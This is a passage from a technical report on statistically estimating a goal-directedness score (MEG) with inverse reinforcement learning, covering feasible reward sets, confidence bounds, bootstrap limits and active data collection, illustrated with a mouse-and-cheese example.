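Another way to exclude constant rewards is to require every action that the system doesn't take to be worse by some margin. Metelli and colleagues show that this can fail in the same way. In their example, some rewards meet the requirement in the true environment, but none do in an estimated environment with slightly different transition probabilities. An observer who took the lack of a fitting reward as a sign that the system has no goal would be misled by a tiny estimation error.

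### The size of the set

An observer might instead measure the size of the feasible set. A natural measure is the fraction of reward tables with entries between −1 and 1 that are in the set. For a deterministic policy, this fraction equals Xu and Rivera's probability P_reward if all such tables are equally likely.

As with the one-step mouse, this fraction is the same for every deterministic policy if there is only one step and each state and action has its own reward. With more steps, the fraction can differ between policies. Two boxes and two steps give 16 deterministic policies, so the average fraction is 6.25%. It is 7.8% for the mouse that heads for the cheese box and 4.7% for a mouse that stays where it is at the first step, whichever box it starts in. When a reward table makes one box more valuable at the second step, going there tends to be optimal from both boxes, so policies that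 converge on one box are optimal more often.

A small Hausdorff distance does not guarantee a small error in size. The feasible set is convex, and for a deterministic policy it contains a cube with sides of length 2/(H + 1), made up of rewards near 1 for the actions the policy takes and near −1 for the others. It follows that if the observer has identified the policy correctly and the distance is at most ε, the true and estimated sizes differ by at most a factor of

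(1 + (H + 1)ε)^(SAH)

The exponent is the number of entries in the reward table, because small errors in the entries can multiply together. With two boxes, two steps and ε = 0.01, the factor is 1.27, which is just small enough to distinguish 7.8% from 4.7%. With 40 states, 4 actions, 12 steps and the same ε, the factor is above 10^100. This is a worst case, and errors in different entries may partly cancel, but the guarantee is useless at that scale.

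The logarithm of the set's size is easier to estimate than the size itself. Its error per state and step is at most A ln(1 + (H + 1)ε), or 0.49 nats in the larger example. For comparison, a set of average size has a logarithm of −1.39 nats per state and step. An observer could reduce the error by choosing a smaller ε, but a tenfold reduction takes about a hundred times as many samples.

### One rare action

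All of this applies to deterministic policies. If a system mixes two actions in the same state, both actions must be equally good under every feasible reward. Each such equality removes a dimension from the set, just as the condition x = y reduces a square to a line. The set's size therefore drops to zero, even if the system takes the second action only once in a million times.

Suppose the one-step mouse goes towards the cheese 99% of the time and the reward depends only on whether it gets the cheese. Until the mouse makes its first mistake, the estimated set contains every reward that is higher with the cheese than without it. After the mistake, only rewards that are the same either way remain. There is an even chance that the first mistake comes within the first 69 runs. If the only mistake comes in the 69th run, the estimate of MEG for getting the cheese falls from 0.69 to 0.62, close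 to the true value of 0.64.

The Hausdorff distance between two feasible sets never exceeds 1, because every feasible set contains the zero reward and no entry of any reward is further than 1 from zero. A single tie is enough to change the feasible set by this maximum, because every reward in the set with the tie is at least 1 away from the reward that assigns 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it.

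If the dynamics are known and the data include at least one observation of every state at every step, the estimated set of rewards is either correct or too large, and more data can only shrink it. This is because the observer can miss an action that the system takes, but can't see one that it never takes.

Metelli and colleagues extend their analysis to stochastic policies by assuming that the system takes every action either never or with at least some known probability π_min. (They still assume that the policy is optimal.) The observer then needs at least

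SH ln(1/δ) / (8 ln(1/(1 − π_min)))

calls in the hardest problems, even with known dynamics. The proof compares a system that always takes one action with a system that takes another action with probability π_min, in a single state and at a single step. An observer who samples that state n times misses the rare action with probability (1 − π_min)^n. For π_min = 0.01, keeping this probability below 0.05 takes 299 samples, and the observer has to sample every state and step that often because the exception could be anywhere.

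The accuracy ε doesn't appear in this bound, because the observer either sees the rare action or gets the set badly wrong. As π_min approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, and Metelli and colleagues conclude that nobody can learn the set without the assumption. They also adapt the uniform-sampling algorithm to this case, so that it keeps sampling until it is unlikely to have missed an action. The number of samples it needs to learn the policy matches the bound up to constants and logarithmic factors.

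For measuring goal-directedness, the assumption of optimality is a bigger problem than the number of samples. All the ε-greedy agents that MacDermott and colleagues tested in CliffWorld take every action in every square with positive probability, so, like the 80% mouse, they have the same feasible set as an agent that moves at random. This method could not tell them apart with any amount of data, although their MEG scores differ widely.

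### Experts that fall short

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) allows some imperfect behaviour. The observer watches one optimal expert and several sub-optimal ones. For each sub-optimal expert, the observer knows an upper bound ξ on how far its expected return falls below the optimal expert's from any starting state. For example, a racing team might have recordings of a champion and of several test drivers whose skill level it knows.

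In a two-state example, the optimal expert takes one action in the first state and a suboptimal expert takes another. The optimal expert's behaviour implies that its action has at least as high a reward as the suboptimal expert's. The suboptimal expert's behaviour implies that the difference is at most ξ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ξ is 0.1, including the suboptimal expert reduces the share of rewards that fit from 50% to 9.5%.

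A suboptimal expert adds information only about actions that it takes and the optimal expert doesn't, so one that behaves identically to the optimal expert adds none. If the suboptimal expert visits a state once on average and takes a bad action there with probability 0.1, that action can be worse than the best one by at most 10ξ, because a larger gap would push the expert's expected loss above the bound ξ.

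The smaller set costs more data. Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating it is at least as hard as estimating the set for the optimal expert alone. A further lower bound applies when ξ is small compared with p, the smallest probability with which the suboptimal experts take their actions. It is on the order of

(ξ/p)² S ln(1/δ) / (ε²p)

where ξ is the largest of the experts' bounds. Unlike the bound for a stochastic optimal expert, this one depends on ε, because the observer now needs to know how often an expert takes an action and not just whether it does. If ξ is at most p for every suboptimal expert, uniform sampling again achieves the lower bounds up to constants and logarithms.

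Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not require an optimal expert. Each demonstrator has a declared upper bound on its shortfall, and the set contains the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its bound. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. One of their theorems gives a condition that guarantees it shrinks. Suppose the earlier demonstrators have visited 100 combinations of state and action, and a new one spends 20% of its time on other combinations. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's declared bound is below 0.2/100, or 0.002, on a scale where all rewards add up to 1.

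There is also a bound on how badly the truly optimal policy could perform under any reward that remains in the set. This bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small declared bound on its shortfall. It can also be small without such a mixture, if the demonstrators' different weaknesses together rule out all the wrong rewards. This second result requires the declared bounds to be nearly tight, and both results require that no declared bound is too low.

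Kim and colleagues tested demonstrators in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 teleporting portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and provided 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The policy that was optimal under the recovered reward had a shortfall of 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty, while the shortfall for a maximum entropy method stayed at about 0.55. That method fixed β at 1 for every demonstrator, so the comparison doesn't show how well a method that fits β, as MEG does, would have performed.

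Under either relaxation, the feasibility of a reward is still not evidence of a goal. Every demonstrator has a shortfall of zero under a constant reward, so constant rewards satisfy any upper bound. The bounds exclude rewards under which the imperfect behaviour would have a large shortfall, but they leave indifference and many weak preferences feasible. Kim and colleagues call the constant reward degenerate and avoid it by choosing the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline, such as a random policy. This comparison with random behaviour brings their method closer to a goal-directedness score.

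Lazzati and colleagues define a version of the set that also has a lower bound on the shortfall. A positive lower bound excludes constant rewards, but the set is still rarely empty, because almost any policy falls short by a moderate amount under some reward.

The declared shortfall is also close to what an observer of an unfamiliar system wants to find out. Kim and colleagues suggest starting unknown bounds high and gradually lowering them while checking how well the recovered reward performs. To use the smallest shortfall that leaves any reward in the set as a score, the observer would first have to restrict the rewards to those that express a goal. Otherwise every system would score zero, because a constant reward makes all behaviour optimal.

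## Confidence bounds on fitted rewards and on the score

An observer who assumes a model of how a system makes mistakes can estimate which of the rewards that fit its behavior are plausible, and how far a fitted reward may be from the true one. Published methods for this include Bayesian posteriors, finite-sample bounds and large-sample intervals. They all apply to the reward or to a policy learned from it, so getting an interval for the goal-directedness score takes another step. As before, calculations without a named source are original to this report.

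### A posterior over rewards

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a robot that has learned a task from demonstrations. They ask how much return it could lose compared with the best policy under the demonstrator's unknown reward. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Assume that the demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to exp(cQ), where Q is the action's value if all later choices are optimal and c is a fixed rationality parameter. With a prior over rewards, this gives a posterior.
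2. Draw many rewards from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that wanders through the possible rewards and spends more time on the plausible ones.
3. Compute the robot's loss under each sampled reward.
4. Sort the losses and read off a high one as the bound.

The last step estimates the *value at risk*, for example the loss that only 5% of the posterior exceeds. With 1,000 sampled rewards, the 950th smallest loss is an estimate of it. Brown and Niekum's formula uses the 961st instead, which gives 95% confidence that the estimate is not too low. This margin accounts only for the randomness of the sampling, and it assumes independent draws, whereas successive draws from a Markov chain resemble one another.

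They tested the procedure on 200 random 9-by-9 grids with eight kinds of terrain and 100-step demonstrations. On average, the bound on the loss was 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine, and it held in 98% of cases. An earlier bound by Syed and Schapire, based on Hoeffding's inequality, is 143 after one demonstration and takes 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

Syed and Schapire's bound, though, holds whatever the true reward is, while the validity of the Bayesian bound depends on the prior and on c. In these experiments the true rewards were random draws from the set that the prior covers, which favours the Bayesian bound. When the demonstrator acted at random in a fifth of the steps, the Bayesian bound stayed reliable for c up to 10, but at c = 50 it often understated the loss.

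*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) turns the bound into a stopping rule. It divides the loss by the gap between the optimal policy and a random one, so 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than random. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when the 95% upper confidence bound on this normalised loss is below a threshold.

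In simulated grid and driving tasks, the true loss was nearly always below the threshold when the rule stopped. A simpler rule, which stops once the learned policy no longer changes, was much less accurate. A bound by Abbeel and Ng would require 65,000 demonstrations for a threshold of 0.5 and 1.6 million for a threshold of 0.1. In a study with eleven people, the robot needed demonstrations in 22% of the states in the grid task and 25% in the driving task, although 14% and 8% of the demonstrations, respectively, were suboptimal.

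A robot can have enough demonstrations long before an observer can score the demonstrator. Suppose the one-step mouse either wants the cheese (+1) or wants to avoid it (−1), with equal prior probability, and β is 1. After one run that ends at the cheese, the probability that the mouse wants to avoid it is 0.12, and after two it is 0.02. A robot that goes for the cheese therefore passes the test at any threshold after two runs. But a mouse that moves at random produces the same two runs a quarter of the time.

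Fixing the rationality parameter makes the problem worse for the score. With c = 100, the model mouse almost never errs under either goal, so every reward in the posterior implies a score of 0.69. After eight successes in ten runs, the observer would be certain that the score is 0.69, although the plug-in score is 0.19.

A posterior for the score therefore also needs a prior on β, which for this mouse amounts to a prior on its success rate. If all rates are equally likely beforehand, then after eight successes in ten runs the rate lies between 0.53 and 0.92 with probability 0.9. The corresponding scores run from 0.002 to 0.42, so ten runs narrow down the score very little.

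### Two rewards, one score

Bounds on the reward itself face the difficulty that different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour. Take the mouse that needs two correct moves to reach the cheese. Under reward A, the first move earns nothing, and the second earns +1 if the mouse reaches the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Reward B pays 5 for a correct first move and takes the 5 back at the next step:

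| Moves | Reward A | Reward B | Total under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, then correct | 0, then +1 | +5, then −4 | +1 |
| Correct, then wrong | 0, then −1 | +5, then −6 | −1 |
| Wrong, then either | 0, then −1 | 0, then −1 | −1 |

Each route has the same total under both rewards, although their entries differ by as much as 5 and arriving at the cheese looks unpleasant under reward B. For each β, both rewards therefore have the same soft-optimal policy, so the score must also be the same. For a mouse that is soft-optimal with β = ln 2, the score is 0.23 under either reward.

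This is an example of *shaping*, which means adding a state-dependent amount to the reward and subtracting its expected value at the next step. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that shaping leaves the likelihood of the behaviour unchanged. Multiplying the original and shaped rewards by β leaves them differing only by a shaping term, so they give the behaviour the same likelihood at every level of rationality, and maximizing over β cannot distinguish them.

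The same doesn't hold for rewards that only share an optimal policy. A reward that slightly favors muffin over cake and one that strongly favors it both make the muffin optimal, but they give different predictions at any finite β.

### Finite-sample bounds

To bound the error of a fitted reward, researchers first have to choose one member of each family of equivalent rewards. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one with the smallest mean square over the states and actions that the system visits. They assume that the system maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its actions, where λ is known and corresponds to 1/β.

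The method fits a policy to the recorded actions by penalised maximum likelihood, takes λ times its logarithm as a provisional reward, and then removes the part that shaping could have produced. The data are N successive steps of one long run. Up to constants and logarithms, the mean squared error of the reward is, with high probability, at most

λ² × [ misfit + τD/N ]

Misfit is how far the best policy in the chosen class is from the system's own policy, and D measures the complexity of the class. τ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which the system's state no longer depends on where it started. If τ is 50, then 10,000 recorded steps carry about as much information as 200 independent ones.

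The bound requires every policy in the class to give every action at least some minimum probability. It also assumes that the observer can carry out the last step exactly, which requires knowing the dynamics and how often the system visits each state. Belomestny and colleagues provide a version that estimates both from the trajectory, which adds further error terms.

The squared error shrinks much more slowly if the observer assumes only that action values vary smoothly over a d-dimensional state space. If the action values have ν derivatives, the squared error shrinks like N^(−2ν/(2ν + d)), again up to logarithms. With ten dimensions and one derivative, halving the squared error takes 64 times as much data. Belomestny and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same exponent for a closely related family of rewards, so no method can achieve a better exponent for that family.

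*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* instead lets the observer fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy. For example, the observer might declare that doing nothing always earns zero. A classifier then estimates the probability of each action, and repeated regressions estimate the long-run value of its logarithm under the reference policy. The reward follows by subtraction. For parametric classes, the error is at most about

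√(coverage terms)/(1 − γ) × [ misfit + √(d_Q/n) + √(d_π/(p n)) ]

up to constants and logarithms. Here n counts transitions, γ is the discount factor, d_Q and d_π are the complexities of the regression and the classifier, and p is the smallest probability that the system or its estimate gives to any action.

The coverage terms depend on the normalisation. Using an action that the system takes 1% of the time as the zero point can make the bound a hundred times larger than normalising by the system's own policy. In simulations with 40 actions, an older method that relies on one such anchor action had a mean squared error above 4, while the new method's stayed below 0.5. The score is the same under every normalisation.

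Rewards are also hard to estimate from nearly deterministic behaviour, because the last term grows as p shrinks. If p falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, keeping that term the same takes a hundred times as many transitions.

The estimated policy can provide a more direct route to the score. Suppose the reward may depend freely on states and actions, so that the score per step is ln A minus the entropy of the policy. If the observer averages the log-probabilities of the fitted policy over new data and adds ln A, the result has an expected value of

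score − KL(system's policy, fitted policy)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per step. Belomestny and colleagues bound this divergence in the same theorem as the reward. A divergence of 0.001 nats makes the estimated score 0.001 too low on average, whatever the error in the reward.

### Large-sample intervals

Finite-sample bounds have unspecified or very large constants, so they seldom produce an interval worth reporting. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) derive intervals of the form estimate ± 1.96 standard errors from n independent trajectories of fixed length. These intervals are valid only in the limit of large n.

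The confidence bounds cover quantities that depend smoothly on the policy and the dynamics, such as the return the system would get if it lost some of its actions. Since the logarithm of the policy is one of the equivalent rewards, the observer can use it to compare the returns of two policies without determining which reward is the true one.

The main obstacle is bias. A flexible classifier's error in estimating the action probabilities shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, and an error of that size in the final estimate would be much larger than the standard error. To prevent this, van der Laan and colleagues add a correction that cancels the estimate's first-order dependence on errors in the fitted policy and dynamics. The remaining bias depends on products of these errors, which are much smaller.

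The score for unrestricted rewards needs no such correction if the observer evaluates the fitted policy on new trajectories, because the KL term above is already quadratic in the error of the fitted log-probabilities. If they are typically off by 0.1, the KL term is only about 0.005 nats per step.

van der Laan and colleagues also require a positive lower bound on all action probabilities. A mouse that never errs violates this assumption. So does any system that rules out some of its actions, which is just what one expects of a highly goal-directed one.

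### From an interval for the reward to one for the score

Suppose a confidence bound puts every entry of the reward within η of its true value. For a fixed β, changing each entry by at most η changes the predictive gain over H steps by at most 2|β|Hη. If the observer restricts β to between −B and B, the score under this restriction can therefore be wrong by at most 2BHη.

In the muffin eater example, an error of 0.01 in two rewards lowered the score from 1.10 to 0.38, because the best β for the true reward was infinite. With β capped at 10, the score for the true reward is 0.45, and the same error lowers it by only 0.08, within the formula's bound of 0.2. However, the cap also prevents a perfectly consistent eater from reaching the maximum score.

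For a known goal, the observer can skip fitting a reward and start from a confidence interval for the expected return. The score is zero when the expected return equals that of a random policy, and it rises as the return moves away in either direction. The observer therefore computes the score at both ends of the interval and uses the smaller and larger values as limits, except that the lower limit is zero if the random policy's return lies inside the interval. The resulting interval contains the true score whenever the original interval contains the true expected return.

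The width of a confidence interval can change a lot when the interval is converted into one for the score. Raising the mouse's success rate from 50% to 51% adds 0.0002 nats to its score, but raising it from 99% to 100% adds 0.056, about 280 times as much. The slope of the score at success rate p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1.

Suppose a mouse succeeds in all 20 observed runs. Its plug-in score is 0.69, the value MacDermott and colleagues give for a perfect mouse. But a mouse with success rate p succeeds in all 20 runs with probability p^20, which is about 0.05 at p = 0.86. The one-sided 95% lower limit on the success rate is therefore 0.86, and the score at that rate is 0.29.

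| Runs without a mistake | Lower limit on success rate | Lower limit on score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

It takes 159 flawless runs to establish a score of at least 0.6. For 20 runs, a uniform prior on the success rate gives nearly the same lower limit, 0.30.

The same 20 runs constrain the size of the reward even less. With β fixed at 1, the reward for getting the cheese exceeds that for missing it by at least 1.82, but there is no upper limit, because a mouse with an enormous preference would have behaved the same way. After 1,000 flawless runs, the lower limit is 5.8 and there is still no upper limit, even though the score is by then known to lie between 0.67 and 0.69.

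If the goal is unknown, a lower limit on the score is easier to get than an upper one. With enough trajectories, the held-out score minus 1.645 standard errors is a 95% lower limit on the score for the whole class. An upper limit has to account for all the rewards the observer didn't choose.

### When resampling works

The *bootstrap* is a popular way to get confidence intervals without a formula. The observer draws n trajectories with replacement from the n recorded ones, repeats all the fitting, and recomputes the score. After about a thousand repetitions, the interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the scores.

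This works well for the 80% mouse with a few hundred runs. At 473 runs, it gives roughly the ±0.05 that the standard error formula predicts. But the observer has to resample whole trajectories. For the mouse that takes either all ten crumbs in a run or none, resampling single choices makes the interval too narrow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

The method fails when a record has no mistakes. Every resample of 20 successes is again 20 successes, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0.69. This can also happen with imperfect mice. The mouse that succeeds 80% of the time makes no mistakes in 11% of ten-run samples, so a nominal 95% interval misses its true score at least 11% of the time.

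The bootstrap fails for a different reason when the true score is zero. The mouse's score is about m²/2 near random behaviour, where m is its average return. In *Inference on Functionals under First Order Degeneracy*, Chen and Fang (2019) use the squared mean as their simplest example of a quantity whose first derivative is zero at the true value. They prove that the standard bootstrap is then inconsistent unless the second derivative is also zero.

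The resamples centre on the observed average, which is almost never exactly zero. The curve m²/2 has a slope at the observed average, and this slope adds unwanted variation of the same size as the variation the observer wants to measure. More data don't help, because both kinds of variation shrink like 1/n.

A random mouse has a true score of zero. Resampled scores are never negative, and with more than about 1,000 runs, fewer than 2.5% of the resamples contain equally many successes and failures and so score zero. The lower end of the interval is then always above zero, so the interval always misses the true score.

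Babu's correction subtracts the slope's contribution from each resampled difference, but it requires a smooth function. If the observer counts only pursuit of the cheese and scores avoidance as zero, the second derivative jumps at m = 0 and the correction no longer applies. For this case, Chen and Fang propose an extension that estimates the second-order behaviour separately and applies it to the resampled averages.

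For a known goal, a simpler method is to compute an interval for the return or success rate and convert it into an interval for the score. If a mouse gets the cheese in 55 of 100 runs, an exact 95% interval for its success rate is 0.45 to 0.65. This includes 0.5, where the score is 0, so the interval for the score runs from 0 to about 0.05. The conversion also works when every run succeeds, if the success-rate interval is exact and doesn't come from resampling.

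When the goal is unknown, resampling adds the overfitting bias a second time. Refitting the reward on each resample raises the average score by about d/(2n), on top of the same bias in the original estimate. With CliffWorld's 39 weights and 400 trajectories, the resampled scores centre about 0.10 nats above the truth, which is as much as the entire score of the agent that acts at random in 70% of steps. The observer can estimate the bias by subtracting the original estimate from the average resampled score. Subtracting this difference once from the original estimate removes most of the error when n is well above d.

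## Choosing where to collect data

An observer who can choose where a run starts, or change the environment, may need fewer runs than one who can do neither. Most methods for making these choices come from active IRL, which aims to recover the reward function. The best data for recovering a reward function can give a misleading goal-directedness score. As before, calculations without a named source are original.

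### Exploring to learn a reward

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers an observer who doesn't know the dynamics and has no generative model. Every run begins in the same state, and the observer has to act to reach any other state. In each state they visit, they can ask an expert which action to take.

Suppose four paths lead to four different objects, and the expert recommends the path to a carrot. The expert may prefer the treasure at the end of another path but recommend the carrot because the path to the treasure is too hard to follow. The observer therefore has to try the paths as well as ask about them.

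The paper's algorithm, AceIRL, starts from a bound on the error in the reward for each state, action and step:

C_t(s, a) = (H − t) R_max × min(1, 2√(2ℓ/N))

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, N is the number of times the observer has tried action a in state s at step t, and ℓ = ln(24SAHN²/δ). The bound is conservative. With 40 states, 4 actions, 12 steps and δ = 0.05, it gives no information until N reaches about 195, and at N = 1,000 it is still 47% of its maximum.

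AceIRL then works backwards through the steps to bound the effect of these errors on the value of an action:

E_t(s, a) = min( (H − t) R_max, C_t(s, a) + expected value of max over a′ of E_{t+1}(s′, a′) )

This is ordinary planning with uncertainty in place of reward. In the greedy version of AceIRL, the observer follows the policy that collects the most uncertainty and updates the counts after a fixed number of runs. It stops when the largest E at the starting state is at most a quarter of the target error ε.

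The full version predicts how much each possible exploration policy would reduce the uncertainty, by increasing N by the expected number of new visits. It also ignores policies that are clearly bad under the current reward estimate, because errors that affect only those policies don't matter. The observer can find the best exploration policy by convex optimisation.

Both versions need at most on the order of H⁵R_max²SA/ε² samples, ignoring logarithms. The paper proves the same bound for uniform sampling with a generative model, so having to walk to each state doesn't worsen the guarantee. (The error ε here is a loss in return, so the bound isn't directly comparable with the minimax bound for the Hausdorff distance.) The full version also has a second bound, which is lower if the best action in each state is clearly better than the others and the observer updates the exploration policy often.

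In the experiments, the observer collected samples until the policy learned from the estimated reward had a normalised regret below 0.4, where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 the worst. These are the average numbers of samples over 50 repetitions:

| Environment | Generative model, uniform | Random exploration | AceIRL, greedy | AceIRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
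| Double Chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |
| Random MDPs | 22 | 22 | 23 | 21 |

In Four Paths and Double Chain, where the observer updated the policy every 50 runs, the full version of AceIRL needed 40% and 51% fewer samples, respectively, than random exploration. It still needed almost six times as many as uniform sampling with a generative model. In the last two environments, random exploration already did about as well as the generative model, so AceIRL had no room to improve on it.

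Greedy exploration can need more data than random exploration. In Four Paths, it needed almost three times as many samples (52,000) when the observer updated the policy only every 200 runs. It keeps returning to whatever was most uncertain at the last update, even after new visits have resolved that uncertainty.

### Choosing the most informative run

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the observer knows the dynamics, has a prior over rewards, and can choose the state in which the next demonstration starts. For each possible start, the observer computes the expected information gain:

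EIG(start) = E [ ln p(trajectory | reward, start) − ln p(trajectory | start, data so far) ]

The expectation is over rewards drawn from the current posterior and trajectories simulated from each. A starting state has a high value if plausible rewards predict different behaviour there.

The start where a system's actions are hardest to predict isn't always the one that reveals the most about its goal. Suppose a mouse either wants the cheese or wants to avoid it, with equal probability and β = 1. Its next move is equally likely to be toward the cheese or away from it, so the move's entropy is 0.69 nats, and watching it gives an expected 0.33 nats of information about the goal. If the mouse is in a cage with no exits, its next move has the same entropy, but watching it gives no information because the mouse would move at random under either goal.

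An earlier heuristic, which selects demonstrations by the entropy of the predicted actions, has this problem. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a 6-by-6 grid with a "jail" that nobody can leave. It selected demonstrations from the jail every time, and these provided no information. Selecting by expected information gain worked better than this heuristic, random choice, and a heuristic based on uncertain action values, both on this grid and on 7-by-7 grids with random rewards.

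The observer learned more per request from whole trajectories than from single actions. But it learned even more when it could instead request as many single actions as a trajectory contains (8.8 on average), choosing each state separately. The better method depends on how much effort each kind of request takes. Restarting a simulated agent in any state takes almost none, while a human driver would rather drive for a while than label unrelated snapshots.

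### Choosing the environment

Some facts about a reward can't be learned in a given environment, whatever starting states the observer chooses. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x. A square y on that path may also be rewarding, and the observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, the observer learns that y is rewarding and something about how its reward compares with that of x.

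Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity *experimental* and distinguish it from *representational* ambiguity, such as the scale of the reward, which no experiment can remove. They show that if an agent is optimal and its reward depends only on the state, an observer who can set the transition probabilities freely can remove all experimental ambiguity.

The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. Each environment tests all pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. The observer finds the worst state in the same way. Then, in each remaining state, the agent can either stay or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent takes the gamble, the observer raises α, and if it stays, the observer lowers α. By halving the range of α each time,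 the observer finds the value at which the agent is indifferent, which gives the reward of that state relative to the best and worst.

With d states, this takes on the order of log(d/ε) environments. For 40 states and an accuracy of 0.01, fewer than 20 are enough. But the observer has to see the agent's complete policy in each environment, and the agent must never make mistakes. The search leads to choices between nearly equal options, where a soft-optimal agent chooses almost at random. If β times the difference in value is 0.1, the agent takes the better option 52.5% of the time, and the observer needs about 1,080 repetitions to identify that option with 95% confidence.

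Amin and Singh also consider an observer who can choose only from a given set of environments. A greedy rule picks the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of reward functions that still fit the observed behaviour. They tested it on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random ways of choosing mazes. With a single maze, the error was never below 5. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most earlier IRL work used data from one fixed environment and didn't aim to generalise to new tasks.

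*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) extends this approach to soft-optimal experts and recorded trajectories. The observer wants a reward that leads to good policies in every environment in a given set. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the observer knows the expert's temperature.

The method measures how informative an environment is by how much the expert's policy there would change if the weights changed slightly. During a warm-up, the observer goes through all environments in turn. After that, they choose each time the environment that would add the most information about weights that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

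After n rounds with m trajectories each, the loss in the worst environment is at most on the order of d* × d_U/(nm), ignoring logarithms. Here d* is an effective dimension like the one in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound, and d_U is the number of independent directions in the weights that at least one environment can reveal. If the observer instead cycles through the environments, the number of environments replaces d_U in the guarantee. Active choice therefore improves the guarantee when there are many environments and most of them reveal the same directions.

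The experiments show the same pattern. Choosing between environments didn't help when they all revealed the same information about the reward. In sets of ten random environments that differed to varying degrees, the observer learned the reward from 100 demonstrations and tested it on 1,000 new environments. The worst loss was 0.136 with the two-phase method, 0.196 when taking environments in turn and 0.244 with a single environment. Skipping the warm-up reduced the two-phase method's worst loss to 0.126. The theory requires a warm-up whose length the observer can't compute, but these results suggest that this requirement is stronger than necessary.

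With 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. It often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. When an expert wanders at random in an open maze, it shows that no square it can reach is better than the others.

### When the aim is a score

An unsolvable maze can help an observer learn the reward, but not how goal-directed the expert is. The expert can't influence whether it reaches the goals there, so its MEG for reaching them is 0. Villin and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the temperature, whereas someone measuring goal-directedness has to find out how strongly the system prefers better actions.

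Even in solvable tasks, choosing the states changes what the observer measures, because MEG is an average over the states that the system itself visits. Suppose a mouse enters a house and turns into the kitchen in 90% of runs and into the cellar in the other 10%. Each room has cheese on one side. The mouse goes towards it 90% of the time in the kitchen and moves at random in the cellar. Both rooms offer the same chance of cheese, so the turn at the entrance is no evidence of a goal. The mouse gets the cheese in 86% of all runs, and its MEG is 0.29.

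An observer who wants to cover the house evenly places the mouse in each room equally often. The mouse now gets the cheese in 70% of runs, and the estimated score is 0.08. Collecting more runs this way makes the estimate more precise but does not correct its error.

The observer can correct this by counting each kitchen run 1.8 times and each cellar run 0.2 times, which restores the 86%. To do so, they need to know how often the mouse enters each room and fit a single β to the reweighted data. Scoring the rooms separately and averaging gives 0.33, which is too high because it allows a different β in each room. In longer problems, the weight of each recorded action is how often the system is in that state at that step, divided by how often the observer samples that state at that step. Reweighting cannot correct for states that the system visits but the observer never samples.

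Reweighting also reduces precision. With half the runs in each room, the observer needs 25% more runs than with ordinary recordings to estimate the success rate equally well. The best split, with 84% of the runs in the kitchen, needs 15% fewer runs than ordinary recordings. Controlling the starting room therefore helps little here. It helps more when a state is rare but has a large effect on the return, since ordinary runs would seldom reach it.

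MacDermott and colleagues point out a related limitation of MEG, which is that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if their first actions take them to different parts of the environment. A second mouse that behaves exactly like the first in each room but turns into the cellar in 90% of runs has an MEG of only 0.003. An observer with data from both rooms can report each room's success rate alongside the overall score to show that the mice differ only at the entrance.

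### Tasks that make a goal easier to see

Some choices do help with a score. A task in which random behaviour rarely succeeds gives more evidence per run. Suppose a mouse finds the cheese 80% of the time, whether it has to choose between two tunnels or ten:

| | Two tunnels | Ten tunnels |
|---|---|---|
| MEG (nats) | 0.19 | 1.36 |
| Runs to detect the goal | 20 | 3 |
| Runs to measure MEG to within a quarter of its value | 510 | 68 |
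| Runs to measure MEG to within 0.05 nats | 473 | 3,160 |

With ten tunnels, the probability of finding the cheese at least twice in three runs is 0.03 for a random mouse and 0.90 for this mouse. The harder task is worse only if the observer needs to measure the score to a fixed absolute accuracy, because its score changes more steeply with the success rate. The two tasks also have separate scores, and a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time with two tunnels may well do worse with ten.

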